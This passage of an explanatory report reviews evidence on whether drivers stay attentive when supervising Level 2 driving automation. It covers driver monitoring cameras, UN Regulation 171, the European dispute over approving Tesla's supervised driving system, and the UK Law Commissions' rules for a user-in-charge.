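Group C provides far more driving data, and its drivers were doing something else for about a third of their time under Pilot Assist from the beginning. In a statistical model that accounted for repeated observations of the same driver, their odds of doing something else were 2.25 times as high under Pilot Assist as in manual driving in the first two weeks and 1.34 times as high in the second two. The second difference could be due to chance. By then, the drivers were doing other things more often in manual driving, while the percentage under Pilot Assist had hardly changed, so the lower ratio does not mean they had become more attentive.

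It isn't clear why group C was so different. Its cars had lane-centring that stayed on through more bends and exits, and more insistent warnings to hold the wheel. But for this group the researchers also sought people who drove a lot on motorways, and they changed the training. Groups A and B heard mainly about the system's limits, whereas group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate the system. Any of these changes could have made the drivers more relaxed.

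The percentages also overstate how long the drivers looked away, because a person can hold a phone or drink coffee while watching the road. They include time spent only holding a phone, which took up 9% of group C's driving time, while pressing or swiping one took up 0.5%. Driving with both hands off the wheel was rare, though in group A it rose from 0.5% to 6.2% of the time under Pilot Assist.

An earlier IIHS and MIT trial reached a similar conclusion about Pilot Assist, but it is not independent support because it used an earlier version of group A's data. It also included a second car, a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that the Evoque's drivers were more likely to look at or pick up a phone when using the system than when driving manually. They did this more as they got used to the system,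 but they did not text more. They were also no more likely to take both hands off the wheel, apparently because they still had to steer.

Other trials provide better evidence that drivers pay less attention over time. In one, 14 people who had never used partial automation each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, together covering about 12,000 miles on Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. Over the month, they increasingly looked away and did other things in the seconds around the car's attention reminders, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). The analysis covered only the periods around the reminders, so it doesn't show how attentive drivers were during the long stretches between them.

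The Salt Lake City participants also kept their cars for ordinary driving during the six to eight weeks between the two sets of brain recordings. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, by Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, reports that they used automation more than 70% of the time and that, as they got used to it, they did other tasks more often and set off more warnings. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety interpreted this as a more relaxed way of monitoring the car.

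It also found that people used automation less when the driving was demanding. This complicates every comparison between automated and manual driving in ordinary use. Drivers switch the system on where the road is easy, and they might well eat on an easy road even when driving manually. Someone who wants to read a message may also turn the automation on first. Differences between the two modes therefore partly reflect when people choose automation, and may exaggerate its effect on drivers.

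Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, combined four sets of recordings from everyday driving and compared times when a Level 2 system was on with times when it was available but off. Drivers took up other tasks more often, and spent more of their time on them, with the system on. The comparison is somewhat tighter because it excludes roads where the system would not work, but it does not account for drivers choosing when to use the system.

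In the same recordings, newcomers to Level 2 took longer over tasks on the central screen and instrument panel than experienced users did. Experienced users may therefore turn to the screen more often but spend less time on it each time, a pattern that the total time spent on other tasks may not show.

### How long drivers look away

The longer a driver glances away from the road, the more the situation ahead can change before they look back. Researchers often count such glances when they last more than two seconds, because these are associated with a higher risk of crashing. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 61 metres in two seconds.

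In *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?*, Ebel, Berger and colleagues (2022) measured glances at the central touchscreen in more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars between October 2021 and January 2022. Employees drove the cars for tests, transfers and leisure. A camera behind the steering wheel tracked their eyes while the car logged every touch. The researchers grouped touches less than ten seconds apart into sequences, and dropped any in which the car was stationary, a passenger was aboard or the automation changed partway through. Of the remaining 10,139 sequences, 8,655 came from manual driving, 770 from adaptive cruise control alone and 714 from adaptive cruise control combined with lane-centring, a Level 2 system.

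Average glances at the screen were 12% longer with cruise control and 20% longer with the Level 2 system than in manual driving. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical glance lasted about 1.25 seconds in manual driving and 1.5 seconds at Level 2. Long glances increased much more. In the same model, about 28% of sequences in manual driving included a glance of over two seconds, compared with just over half with cruise control and 59% at Level 2. The odds of a sequence including such a glance were 3.6 times as high at Level 2 as in manual driving.

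Drivers adjusted to the road, generally taking shorter looks at higher speeds and on bends. With the Level 2 system on, they were no more likely than in manual driving to press a simple button, but they were more likely to work through a list or explore the map. With cruise control alone, they did all three more often than in manual driving, and map use rose most. This suggests that drivers save awkward tasks for when the car is helping. The choice of tasks could also explain the longer glances, because a map takes longer to read in any car and the model compared driving modes without separating quick taps from map searches. Whatever the reason, the safety risk is much the same when a supervising driver looks away for three seconds.

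Ebel and colleagues suggested that limits on how long a screen may occupy a driver should vary with the level of automation instead of being fixed, if people had kept their driving about equally safe at each level. It is doubtful that they had. When a car holds its own lane, it is less likely to drift onto the verge during a three-second glance. But a supervising driver has to notice when the car stops holding its lane, and the glance lasts just as long when that happens.

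Alberto Morando's group found a similar shift among Tesla drivers when it studied motorway driving around the moments when Autopilot was disengaged. Ebel and colleagues report that average glances down and towards the central screen were about 0.3 seconds longer with Autopilot on, and that the proportion lasting more than two seconds rose by 425%, to just over five times the manual figure. They cite this alongside their own Mercedes figure, a 263% increase. The two figures are not really comparable, because Morando's group measured long glances as a share of all glances, whereas the Mercedes figure is for the odds that a whole sequence contained one.

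Two other road studies found no significant change in the average length of glances away from the road. One, an earlier study by Morando's group, still found that drivers spent less time looking at the centre of the road. The other, by Noble and colleagues, found that drivers under Level 2 automation looked away more often and took more long glances, but it found no significant difference in how readily they took up other tasks. A few very long glances may barely change the average when most glances are short. Both studies also counted every glance away from the road ahead, including mirror checks, while the Mercedes system could count glances at the screen separately.

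A change in gaze may also be a sensible response to a change in the driver's role. In the simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), people looked at a tablet more often and at the speedometer less often when the car was driving than when they drove themselves. Checking the speed less often makes sense when the car controls it, unless the driver is supposed to check that the car gets it right.

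### Drivers who kept watching

Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2019. They reported that Tesla drivers using Autopilot stayed functionally vigilant, meaning that they still noticed when they needed to take over and did so. Functional vigilance is a better standard than where drivers look, because a driver who sometimes looks at a screen but catches every failure is doing the job.

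The finding is hard to generalize to other drivers, because people who buy a car partly for its automation may know its weaknesses unusually well. If Autopilot often needed help at the time, they also had plenty of reason to watch it. Takeovers are also easier to count than failures to take over, because the data contain little evidence of a driver missing a small error that the car then corrects.

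Stapel provides more evidence that attention does not simply decline with automation. In everyday motorway driving, people turned their heads away from the road ahead less during two months with automation than during one month of manual driving. Most glance studies would suggest the opposite, but head movement is a poor measure of where drivers are looking. A driver can look down at a phone while barely moving their head, and one who stays in one lane has less reason to look over a shoulder. Head movements also increased over the first six weeks of automated driving. Stapel left open whether the drivers were monitoring the road better or worse.

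Gaze is also an imperfect measure of what drivers notice. When Stapel later asked drivers which road users they recognised, they had seen at least 18% of them only in peripheral vision. A system that tracks gaze would count these road users as missed.

Novelty may explain some of the encouraging results. For the first two weeks of the Volvo trial, when drivers were still learning what the car would do, Groups A and B were less occupied with other things under Pilot Assist than in manual driving. A two-week study would therefore have found that automation made people more attentive. Most laboratory and instrumented-car sessions are far shorter than that. Even the Delft and Salt Lake City studies covered only about two months of automated driving, so they can't show what happens after a year or after a first serious scare.

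Drivers probably also behave better when they know they are being watched. Borrowers in the month-long trials knew their cars were recording them, and participants in experimental sessions have instructions to follow and usually a researcher to answer to. Simulators may instead make drivers seem less attentive than they would be on the road, because nobody can get hurt and the simulated road is often deliberately dark, foggy or empty, which makes people sleepy. Cabrall and colleagues found major differences in instructions and conditions between simulator and road experiments on driving vigilance, so a gap between results from the two settings need not come from the automation.

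Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Scanlon's volunteers stayed 99% accurate while their eyelids drooped, so whether automation appeared to harm their attention would depend on which of the two was recorded. Two studies in Stapel's thesis show a similar contrast, with automation worsening performance on the detection task in one but being associated with fewer head turns away from the road in the other.

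### Hands-free cars

Much of this evidence comes from older cars. The borrowed 2017 Volvos and 2020 Tesla required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel or nudge it regularly. Several makers now sell Level 2 systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads while a camera monitors their face. Drivers can do more with their hands free, but the camera can also detect when they look away.

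*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* compared survey answers from regular users of General Motors' hands-free Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three groups said they were more likely to do other things while driving with the system on than when driving unassisted. Super Cruise users were the most likely to believe that this was safer with the system on, and ProPILOT users the least. The answers are self-reported, and people who like to do other things at the wheel may choose the more permissive car, so the survey can't show that hands-free driving changed drivers' behavior or beliefs.

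Recordings of Super Cruise drivers are more reassuring about where drivers look. Fourteen people each drove a Cadillac CT6 for a month, covering 5,514 miles with the system on, and it switched itself off 265 times. About 83% of their glances were on the road just before it switched off, but this fell to 68% immediately afterwards, when they had to drive for themselves again.

Even a camera that keeps most drivers looking ahead most of the time may not be enough to keep drivers attentive. In two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free BlueCruise, one driver was searching for navigation information on the car's screen, and the other was impaired and had been using a phone, according to the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics. Pnina Gershon leads research there on how drivers use such systems and how they adapt to a car that both assists and monitors them.

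## Cars that check whether the driver is paying attention

People who defend supervised driving usually accept that attention fades, but argue that the car can check whether the driver is alert. A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to assess whether the driver is attentive. It can prompt a driver who looks away and stop the car if the driver ignores the prompts. Whether that is enough depends on how much of a driver's attention the sensors can detect.

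### The case for a checked driver

A person and a computer tend to make different mistakes. The computer doesn't get bored, and it measures the gap to the car in front many times a second. But it may fail to recognise a police officer waving traffic onto the hard shoulder, which almost any driver would understand. The driver, though, may be reaching for a sandwich when the queue ahead stops. If each catches most of the other's mistakes, the pair should crash less often than either would alone.

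Put as a formula, the chance that a hazard goes uncorrected is

P(car mishandles it) × P(driver fails to correct the car, given that it has)

Suppose a car mishandles one hazard in 1,000 and its driver misses one in 20 of those mistakes. One hazard in 20,000 then goes uncorrected. If a manual driver would mishandle one in 5,000, the supervised car is four times as safe. But if the driver misses one in four of the car's mistakes, one hazard in 4,000 goes uncorrected, which is worse than manual driving. With these invented figures, supervised driving is safer than manual driving only if the driver misses fewer than one in five of the car's mistakes.

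The probability that a driver fails to correct the car's mistake can be much higher than the driver's ordinary rate of error, because the mistake may come after an hour in which nothing went wrong. The car and driver may also fail together, since fog that hides a lorry from the car's cameras can hide it from the driver. Defenders of these systems rely on driver monitoring to keep the probability of a missed mistake low.

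In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system that handles junctions and lane changes as well as steering and speed. Because the car monitors its driver strictly and continuously, RDW wrote, "the system is safer than other driver assistance systems". It added that driver assistance makes roads safer when people use it correctly. RDW was comparing Tesla's system with its rivals, not with a person driving by hand, and its claim about road safety assumes correct use, which is in dispute.

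General Motors, Ford and BMW have acted on a similar view by offering hands-free driving on motorways. Lex Fridman's group at MIT found that Autopilot users still caught the system's failures, which supports this view.

Jessica Jermakian, head of vehicle research at IIHS, the insurers' research body, said in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* that the institute's data showed no benefit from features such as adaptive cruise control and lane-centring. People were also more likely to be distracted while using them. The article gives driver monitoring as the remedy, which would make it a fix for a problem that the automation created. The same article credits front crash prevention, which needs no driver supervision, with halving front-to-rear collisions.

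### What the sensors detect

The simplest check is whether the driver's hands are on the steering wheel. A torque sensor measures the slight twisting force they apply, so it may not register a hand that rests lightly. A touch-sensitive rim registers contact without any twisting force. Neither sensor detects where the driver is looking.

A camera facing the driver can check whether they are paying attention. Its software finds the face, works out where the head and eyes are pointing, and estimates whether the person is looking at the road, a mirror, the central screen or their lap. If the driver looks away from the road for too long, the car issues a warning. The same camera can measure how far the eyelids are open. Sleepy people blink slowly and their lids droop, so the share of time their eyes are mostly closed is a rough measure of drowsiness.

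Driver monitors in conventional cars have typically detected tiredness indirectly, from steering and pedal inputs. Those inputs provide little information once the car does the steering, which is one reason supervised cars need to observe the driver directly.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | A hand applying some force to the wheel | A hand resting lightly; eyes on a phone |
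| Touch-sensitive rim | A hand on the wheel | Where the driver is looking |
| Camera, head and gaze | Eyes on a screen, a phone or the back seat | Whether the driver has understood what is ahead |
| Camera, eyelids | Drooping lids, long blinks and sleep | A wide-awake driver who is daydreaming |

The third row is the hardest gap to close, because a driver who is planning a difficult conversation may be looking straight at the road. The UN rules for these systems describe monitoring as "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". Eyelid measures help a little, because people's minds often drift when they are tired, but people also daydream when they are rested.

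Sensors also mistake attentive drivers for inattentive ones. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving Beta. Some said Autopilot had switched itself off even though they were supervising it. The interviewees came from online Tesla communities and 91% were men, so the interviews can't show how common this is among drivers in general. The complaint still matters, because a driver who gets too many undeserved warnings starts to ignore them.

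Carmakers face the same trade-off as the watchers in vigilance experiments. A camera that reacts to every one-second glance away from the road will catch nearly all distracted drivers but also warn attentive ones unnecessarily. Waiting longer reduces the annoyance but misses more distracted drivers. Some drivers also deliberately defeat the checks.

### From a reminder to a stopped car

The main international rule on how a car must respond is UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024. It covers Level 2 systems, which it calls "driver control assistance systems". GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists 61 parties that apply it. The United States instead lets manufacturers certify their own cars and checks them once they are on the road.

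*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), issued by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires the system to be off whenever the car starts. The system may become active only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the car can monitor them. It must monitor both hands and eyes. Above 10 km/h, a driver who keeps looking away sets off a series of warnings. The times below are the maximums allowed by the 2024 text, and a carmaker can choose shorter ones or skip stages.

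| Time since the driver looked away | What must have begun | Distance covered at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | A request to look at the road, usually with a sound or vibration as well as a visual signal | 153 metres |
| 8 seconds | A stronger request, always with sound or vibration | 244 metres |
| 13 seconds | An instruction to take direct control at once | 397 metres |
| 18 seconds | An automatic stop | 550 metres |

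The sequence for hands is slower. The first request comes after five seconds with no hand on the wheel, or ten if the camera confirms the driver is watching the road. Sound or vibration must follow within another ten seconds, and the automatic stop within ten more. A car that can change lanes on a motorway with the driver's approval must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane as it stops, if possible and safe.

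Makers must lock out drivers who keep ignoring warnings, no later than when the car begins a second automatic stop in the same trip. The lockout lasts until the next restart. A driver could therefore ignore every warning until the car stops itself the first time, and still be allowed to switch the system back on.

The regulation requires no warning until a driver has looked away for five seconds, which is a long time given that researchers worry about glances of more than two. Nearly all of those glances could end before a warning is required. A look back at the road can count as renewed attention after only a fifth of a second. Makers must deal with drivers who take many short looks away in succession, but the regulation doesn't specify how.

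Monitoring that only meets a minimum standard of this kind is good at catching a driver who has fallen asleep or is absorbed in a film, but much less effective with one who reads a message in four-second glances. Cars with stricter settings may do better, so evidence about one maker's monitoring may not apply to another's.

### Watching an obstacle and hitting it

Even perfect gaze tracking would not predict whether a driver who is looking ahead will act. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this with 106 drivers in three experiments on a test track. The drivers supervised a car that drove very reliably for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to avoid.

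Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the path ahead and their hands on the wheel. The researchers had also told drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The researchers required some drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but this neither made them steer earlier nor prevented crashes.

Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had wrongly expected the car to deal with the object. In Endsley's terms, they perceived the object but misjudged what would happen next. A monitoring system would have rated these drivers attentive up to the moment of impact. A warning about the object might have prevented the collisions, but a car that could give that warning would already have detected the object and could have braked.

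With 76 drivers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. The overall figure combines tests with a garbage bag and tests with a parked car, and some people might knowingly drive over a bag but not into a car. Volunteers on a test track may also assume that the researchers will keep them safe. On the other hand, they had only half an hour to get used to the automation, whereas an owner may have a year, and most owners get no briefing from a researcher.

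The result is a problem for defenders of supervision because the drivers were doing what a monitoring system requires. In the invented example above, a driver who missed 28% of the car's mistakes would make the car and driver together less safe than a person driving manually. But 55 of the 76 drivers avoided a crash without any warning, which is more than the strongest pessimists would predict.

### How drivers respond to being reminded

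Drivers can also learn from the reminders how inattentive they can be before the car responds. That would fit the month-long Tesla trial, where drivers grew less attentive around the reminders, and the rising number of warnings that the Salt Lake City drivers received.

Counts of warnings are hard to interpret. A driver whose warnings stop escalating may have become more attentive, or may have learned to respond to the first prompt and then go back to the phone. Checks on the driver's hands are especially open to this, because the driver can cancel the warning without looking at the road. Gaze checks at least require the driver to look up, if only briefly.

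*Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in Delft that tested both the value of holding the wheel and a different use for the camera. In a desktop simulator, 91 students took drives of less than three minutes while doing a memory task on a laptop. A fallen tree appeared in the road after about a minute and a stalled motorcycle after about two, and the automation could not detect either.

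Two groups of 13 drivers supervised the automation while doing a task on a laptop, and 12 other drivers did the same task while driving manually. In the group with hands off the wheel, ten drivers did not respond to the first obstacle, a tree. In the group that had to keep a hand on the wheel, only two did not respond. Both groups looked away for about three-quarters of the time, so holding the wheel had not kept drivers' eyes on the road. Most had learned from the first obstacle by the time they met the second, and only two in each group failed to respond to it. The manual drivers looked away for about half the time, and none of them hit anything.

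Holding the wheel helped in Delft but made no difference on the test track. The Delft students were busy with a laptop and had to switch quickly to driving, and contact with the wheel may have reminded them of their role or saved them a movement. The drivers on the track had already seen the object but had no plan to act. A hand on the wheel may speed up a response without making drivers realise that they need to respond. However, the Delft groups were small and the simulator was crude.

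The other four groups in Delft drove manually, with the automation ready to take over. If the camera system classified a driver as distracted, the automation took control until the driver looked back at the road. The simpler version did this whenever the driver looked away. The context-aware version intervened only if the car was also predicted to leave the road within roughly a second or hit something within roughly five seconds. Toyota has reportedly worked on a similar idea called "Guardian Angel".

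| Result | Eyes only | Eyes and context |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the drive under automated control | 56% | 17% |
| Distance covered | 1,937 metres | 2,471 metres |
| Satisfaction out of 10, where drivers could see the system's status | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| Time partly off the road | 3% | 4% |
| Collisions with the two obstacles | 12 in 52 encounters | 33 in 50 encounters |

Taking account of the road situation removed most of the interventions, and drivers preferred it. A three-second look at a map matters far less on an empty straight road than behind a braking lorry, so a monitor that ignores the road will give many warnings that seem pointless. Cabrall and colleagues concluded that the change had not harmed safety, and the time spent off the road supports this conclusion.

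The collisions are harder to reconcile with that conclusion. According to the paper, 19 of the 45 occurred while drivers were trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the automation. Another 18 came from malfunctions, such as the car leaving a distracted driver in charge. Only three involved a driver whom the experimenter saw making no effort to avoid the obstacle. Because of a programming error, the camera also waited three seconds before judging a driver distracted, twice as long as in the group's earlier work.

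The experiment suggests that people stay more involved when they drive and the car stands by, but it can't show that such a car is safe. It also exposed the danger that a car that takes and returns control within seconds may be steering when the driver needs to.

### Hands-free driving and distraction warnings

The 2024 text of Regulation 171 left numbered paragraphs empty for hands-free driving, and later amendments fill them in. Some hands-free systems had approval in Europe by spring 2026. RDW listed BMW's system, approved for use on motorways and in combination with automated lane changes, and Ford's BlueCruise, approved through an EU exemption.

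A further set of amendments, the 02 series, lets the car start a manoeuvre such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a statement by the campaign group European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), drivers may take their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere, including in towns. The main safeguard is a check that the driver is looking ahead.

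A UN committee adopted the amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. The new rules could not apply before December 2026, because countries have six months from notification in which a blocking minority can object (European Commission, 2025). A separate proposal from April 2026 would allow hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads under the preceding series of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

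Some governments were uneasy with the pace. The meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) show that in January 2026 Norway's delegate welcomed the stronger driver monitoring in the 02 series but thought that more hands-free driving and more manoeuvres started by the car might bring assistance too close to automated driving. China, which was writing its own national standard at the time and watching the UN rule closely, asked through its delegate whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough.

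The official who had led the drafting replied that each new series added uses and was not meant to repair faults in the last one. That explains why the rule keeps changing, but it isn't evidence about safety. The chair of the meeting then invited all delegations to send data. The 02 series requires makers to monitor their systems in service and report serious crashes, which should eventually produce some data. ETSC argues that Europe also needs an agency to investigate such crashes, as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does in the United States.

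The EU has a separate rule that applies whether or not a car can steer itself. *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning Systems Now Mandatory Across All New EU Vehicles* (Larkin, 2026) reports that since 7 July 2026, every new vehicle sold there has needed a system that warns visually distracted drivers. The system must recognise when a driver looks away from the road or uses a phone or the car's screen. Steering behaviour is generally too unreliable to show this, so makers typically use cameras that track the head and eyes. The article relies heavily on Smart Eye, a supplier of this technology, including for its forecast of lives saved.

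The UN has also adopted a rule on systems that look for signs of drowsiness and warn the driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026) records a vote of 35 to none. The UN text follows an existing EU one.

Consumer ratings also put pressure on carmakers, though they have no legal force. The IIHS safeguard ratings assess whether a Level 2 car monitors both gaze and hands, varies and escalates its alerts, slows down if the driver ignores them, and then locks that driver out of the assistance system. Most systems received the lowest grade in the first round, published in 2024. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, grades assisted driving partly on how well a car keeps its driver engaged, so a carmaker can't earn a high grade through technical ability alone.

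IIHS also plans to make features that detect signs of impairment a requirement for its highest award. This would address a weakness of gaze tracking, because a drunk driver can look straight ahead. American law calls for impairment detection in all new cars by 2027, but according to Motor1, federal regulators told Congress in February 2026 that they knew of no in-vehicle technology that could passively measure a driver's alcohol level.

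### The dispute over Tesla's system in Europe

RDW tested Tesla's system for more than 18 months before approving it. The approval covered only the Netherlands at first. Other EU countries may recognise it individually. EU-wide approval requires votes in favour from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

Supporters have cited the driver's legal responsibility. An Estonian official was worried about speeding but said the country accepted the system because responsibility stays with the driver, Just Auto reported in June. Denmark's road authority likewise said that drivers are responsible for keeping to the speed limit. This determines who is fined for speeding, but drivers who check the speedometer less once the car is driving, as they did in the 2026 simulator study, are less able to keep to the limit.

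Speed became the main objection because the European version of Tesla's FSD could exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. The Swedish Transport Administration wrote that letting automated systems break speed limits systematically "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits", according to the Miami Herald. It recommended a vote against approval unless Tesla limited the margin, though a different agency casts Sweden's vote. The original text of Regulation 171 had barred makers from letting drivers set a standing margin above the limit. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November RDW approved a cut to 10%.

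The name "Full Self-Driving" was also a problem. According to the introduction to Regulation 171, misleading terms can make drivers rely too much on a system, and Germany's transport ministry had criticised the name. Tesla offered to drop it, and the German transport minister supported quick EU-wide approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). The European product is now called Tesla Assisted Driving.

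Neither change answers the objection that people supervise badly. The best evidence on that would be crash rates among ordinary drivers, and Tesla did not have enough of it. The News' *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*, summarising a Reuters investigation, reports that Tesla compared cars driven by its own professional engineers with cars driven manually by ordinary owners. The engineers had covered tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, and the owners had covered hundreds of millions. Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that this made it impossible to compare crash rates.

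If crashes happened once in a million miles on average, a sample of 100,000 miles would contain none about 90% of the time, whether the system was somewhat safer than a manual driver or somewhat more dangerous. Tesla instead used measures such as horn use, indicator use and hard braking, but researchers thought some of these were poor guides to crash risk. The choice of drivers is at least as serious a weakness as the small sample. Trained engineers testing a system at work are among the people least likely to stop paying attention, so their record is weak evidence of how an owner will behave in the eighth month of the same commute.

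Reuters obtained emails in which Tesla urged RDW to start testing quickly and contested a bill of €365,000 for five months of work. RDW offered to make its review less in-depth. The agency told Reuters that it assesses all manufacturers "objectively and independently".

Countries nevertheless continued to approve the system individually, and 12 had accepted it by late November. They included Finland, whose transport agency, Traficom (2026), had not decided in June. Italy was the latest, according to Cook's *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote*. Together, the 12 countries held close to 30% of the EU's population, less than half the share Tesla needs in the EU-wide vote. The same article mentions tests in Belgium in which the system drove too fast through 30 km/h zones and tried to pass cyclists illegally. A supervising driver would have had to notice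 and stop both actions. On 1 December, ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gave 15 December as a possible date for the vote.

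## What the Law Commissions required of the user-in-charge

A supervising driver has to notice the car's mistakes, and neither instructions nor cameras reliably make people do so. On the third view, the car must be safe while nobody watches it, and the person in the seat only has to take over when the car signals. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission set out this view most fully in their joint report of January 2022.

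The British government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles asked for the review in 2018. Nobody had asked either Commission before to adapt the law to circumstances that mostly did not exist yet, and the Commissions knew that reforming too early could stifle innovation and reforming too late could endanger people. They published three consultation papers between November 2018 and December 2020. By their own count, they received 404 written responses and held more than 350 meetings. Respondents included carmakers, insurers, lawyers and road-safety groups, so majority support for a proposal is evidence of what interested parties would accept, not of what drivers can do.

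### The line between driver assistance and self-driving

The review started from the "problem of passivity", the finding that people are worse at monitoring a task than at doing it. The Commissions reasoned that a person who is no longer watching the road or thinking about it can do little about an imminent collision, and that the law should reflect this. Their 2020 paper had acknowledged that law cannot stop people losing concentration or trusting a machine too much, but that unclear rules can make both problems worse.

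The engineering difference between very good driver assistance and self-driving is one of degree. The Commissions still wanted a sharp legal line between them, because "humans either pay attention or they do not". This is too simple as psychology, since attention fades by degrees, but it is easier to defend as a rule about blame. If the law lets a person read email in the driving seat, a court can't fairly convict that person of missing a red light. A rule that required partial attention would leave people unsure how much was enough.

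Under Recommendation 2, a feature is driver assistance, however well it performs, if it needs a person to monitor the road, the vehicle or the way the vehicle drives. This includes watching for a cyclist, a failing brake or a car that has started to wander in its lane.

The Commissions left ministers to set the exact standard for "safely", which does not mean without risk. Of the 89 responses on this point, 24 favoured cars that were safer than the average human driver, and 22 favoured cars as safe as a competent and careful one. The second standard is much higher, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, drowsy or distracted.

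Under the Commissions' proposals, prosecutors could not charge the user-in-charge with speeding or dangerous driving while an authorised feature was driving. A regulator would instead take up any failure with the company that put the car forward for authorisation, and the insurer would compensate anyone hurt without making them prove fault. The Commissions also wanted the line between driver assistance and self-driving to give a clear commercial advantage to makers whose cars are safe without human monitoring. Parliament adopted a similar test in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, though many of the Act's provisions were not in force in early 2026, according to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*.

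### Monitoring and receptivity

The Commissions used SAE's distinction between monitoring and receptivity to explain how a car that may call on a person for help can still pass this test. Monitoring means checking repeatedly for something that may not be there, while receptivity means being in a state where a strong signal will get through. A fire alarm, for example, reaches people who are cooking or reading and have not been monitoring it.

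The distinction fits the laboratory evidence quite well. Mackworth's volunteers missed small double jumps of a pointer, which they had to keep watching for. A fire alarm requires no search, and it is just as loud in the second hour.

Receptivity is awkward as a legal duty, though, because it is a mental state, as the Commissions pointed out in 2020. Observers can see people monitoring or supervising, but for receptivity they can check only that the person is not doing something incompatible with it, such as wearing noise-cancelling headphones. This helps to explain why so many of a user-in-charge's duties are prohibitions.

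The same paper extended the comparison with fire alarms to fire drills, which organisations hold because people may need to rehearse their response to an alarm. Recommendation 43 would let learner drivers rehearse taking back control by acting as a user-in-charge beside an approved instructor in a car with dual controls. The insurer Aviva had warned that, without such practice, people would pass their test and experiment with the system the next day. The recommendation would not provide practice for people who already hold a licence.

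### What a transition demand has to achieve

The Commissions set three conditions for a transition demand, and thought that regulators should refuse to authorise a car that failed any of them.

The signal must reach more than one sense, because a user may be looking away from a dashboard light or unable to hear a chime. Hearing loss affects about 11 million people in the UK, one in six, and profoundly deaf people can hold a car licence. The Commissions therefore wanted a signal that people could feel, such as a tug on the seat belt, as well as signals they could see and hear. Everyone who responded on the point agreed that a person with a hearing impairment should be able to be a user-in-charge. UN Regulation 157, the international rule for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, was less strict, because manufacturers could add either sound or touch to the visual warning.

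The demand must also give the person enough time to regain situational awareness before the transition period ends. The Commissions declined to specify how many seconds that was. The time needed depends on the road, the light, the person's alertness and what they were doing, and research findings differed. A review that the Department for Transport published in April 2021 found some support for ten seconds, the minimum in Regulation 157, but no single accepted figure. German law at the time referred to a "sufficient time buffer" without giving a number. French law required each system's conditions of use to specify a transition period.

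A longer period is not an easy remedy. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, the insurers' motor research centre, mentioned research suggesting that a driver needs 45 seconds. At 110 km/h a car travels about 306 metres in ten seconds and 1,375 metres in 45. A car can use its map to anticipate a motorway exit from that far away, but it may not be able to anticipate fog or a new collision. The Commissions also noted that people given more time may keep watching their film until the last moment.

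The company would therefore have to show, in a documented argument called a safety case, that its chosen period was sufficient, and the authorising body would judge the claim. The Commissions expected that body to issue guidance as evidence accumulated. This approach avoids putting a poorly supported number into an Act of Parliament, but it makes the most important quantity in the scheme depend on the authorising body's ability to challenge the company's data.

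The remaining condition is that the car must reduce the danger if nobody responds to the demand. The Commissions expected it to at least make a controlled stop in its lane with the hazard lights flashing. The company's safety case would include data on how likely users were to miss the demand and what the car would do if they did.

### Sleep, phones and screens

A person who need not watch the road should be free to do something else. Some activities, however, make a signal easy to miss or hard to act on, and the people who responded to the consultations worried most about screens and sleep. Under Recommendation 4, it should initially be an offence for a user-in-charge:

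- to use a mobile device, contrary to regulation 110 of the Road Vehicles (Construction and Use) Regulations 1986, which covers handheld phones and similar devices;
- to be in a position to see a non-handheld screen, contrary to regulation 109 of the same Regulations, unless the screen cuts out at the start of a transition demand;
- to sleep.

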